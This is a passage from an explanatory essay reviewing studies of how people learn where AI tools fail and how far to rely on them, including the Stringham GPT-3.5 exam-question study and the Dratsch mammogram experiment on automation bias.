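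If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates participants had seen, those chances would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids fell by 6 cents, while the value fell by 20 cents. Some of this caution was reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write the prompts themselves. The bids did not differ significantly according to whether the errors had been on easy or hard diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear enough, much as they rely on calculators that can only do arithmetic.

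Stringham and colleagues tested whether people can learn such a pattern. Twenty participants said whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 exam questions, then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts. But it fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit. The sample was small, many participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, and no comparison group judged the questions twice without reading the descriptions.

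An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same questions and descriptions but measured whether people gave more correct answers with the AI's help. It found no improvement. The two results are compatible, because someone can learn that a model's answer is unreliable without knowing the right one. Learning this helps the historian, who can check the baptism registers at the county record office instead.

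The evidence for general training is less direct. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also receive training in AI literacy. But the Boston Consulting Group consultants who received advice on prompting were no better at choosing the right brand than those who had GPT-4 alone. People did not write and mark tests based on their own work in any of these studies, so it is reasonable to infer that doing so helps, but the benefit has not been measured.

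A successful test can also make people careless. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers chose the order deliberately, so the first ten cases were a poor sample of the rest. An afternoon's test has the same weakness if its questions are easier than the later work.
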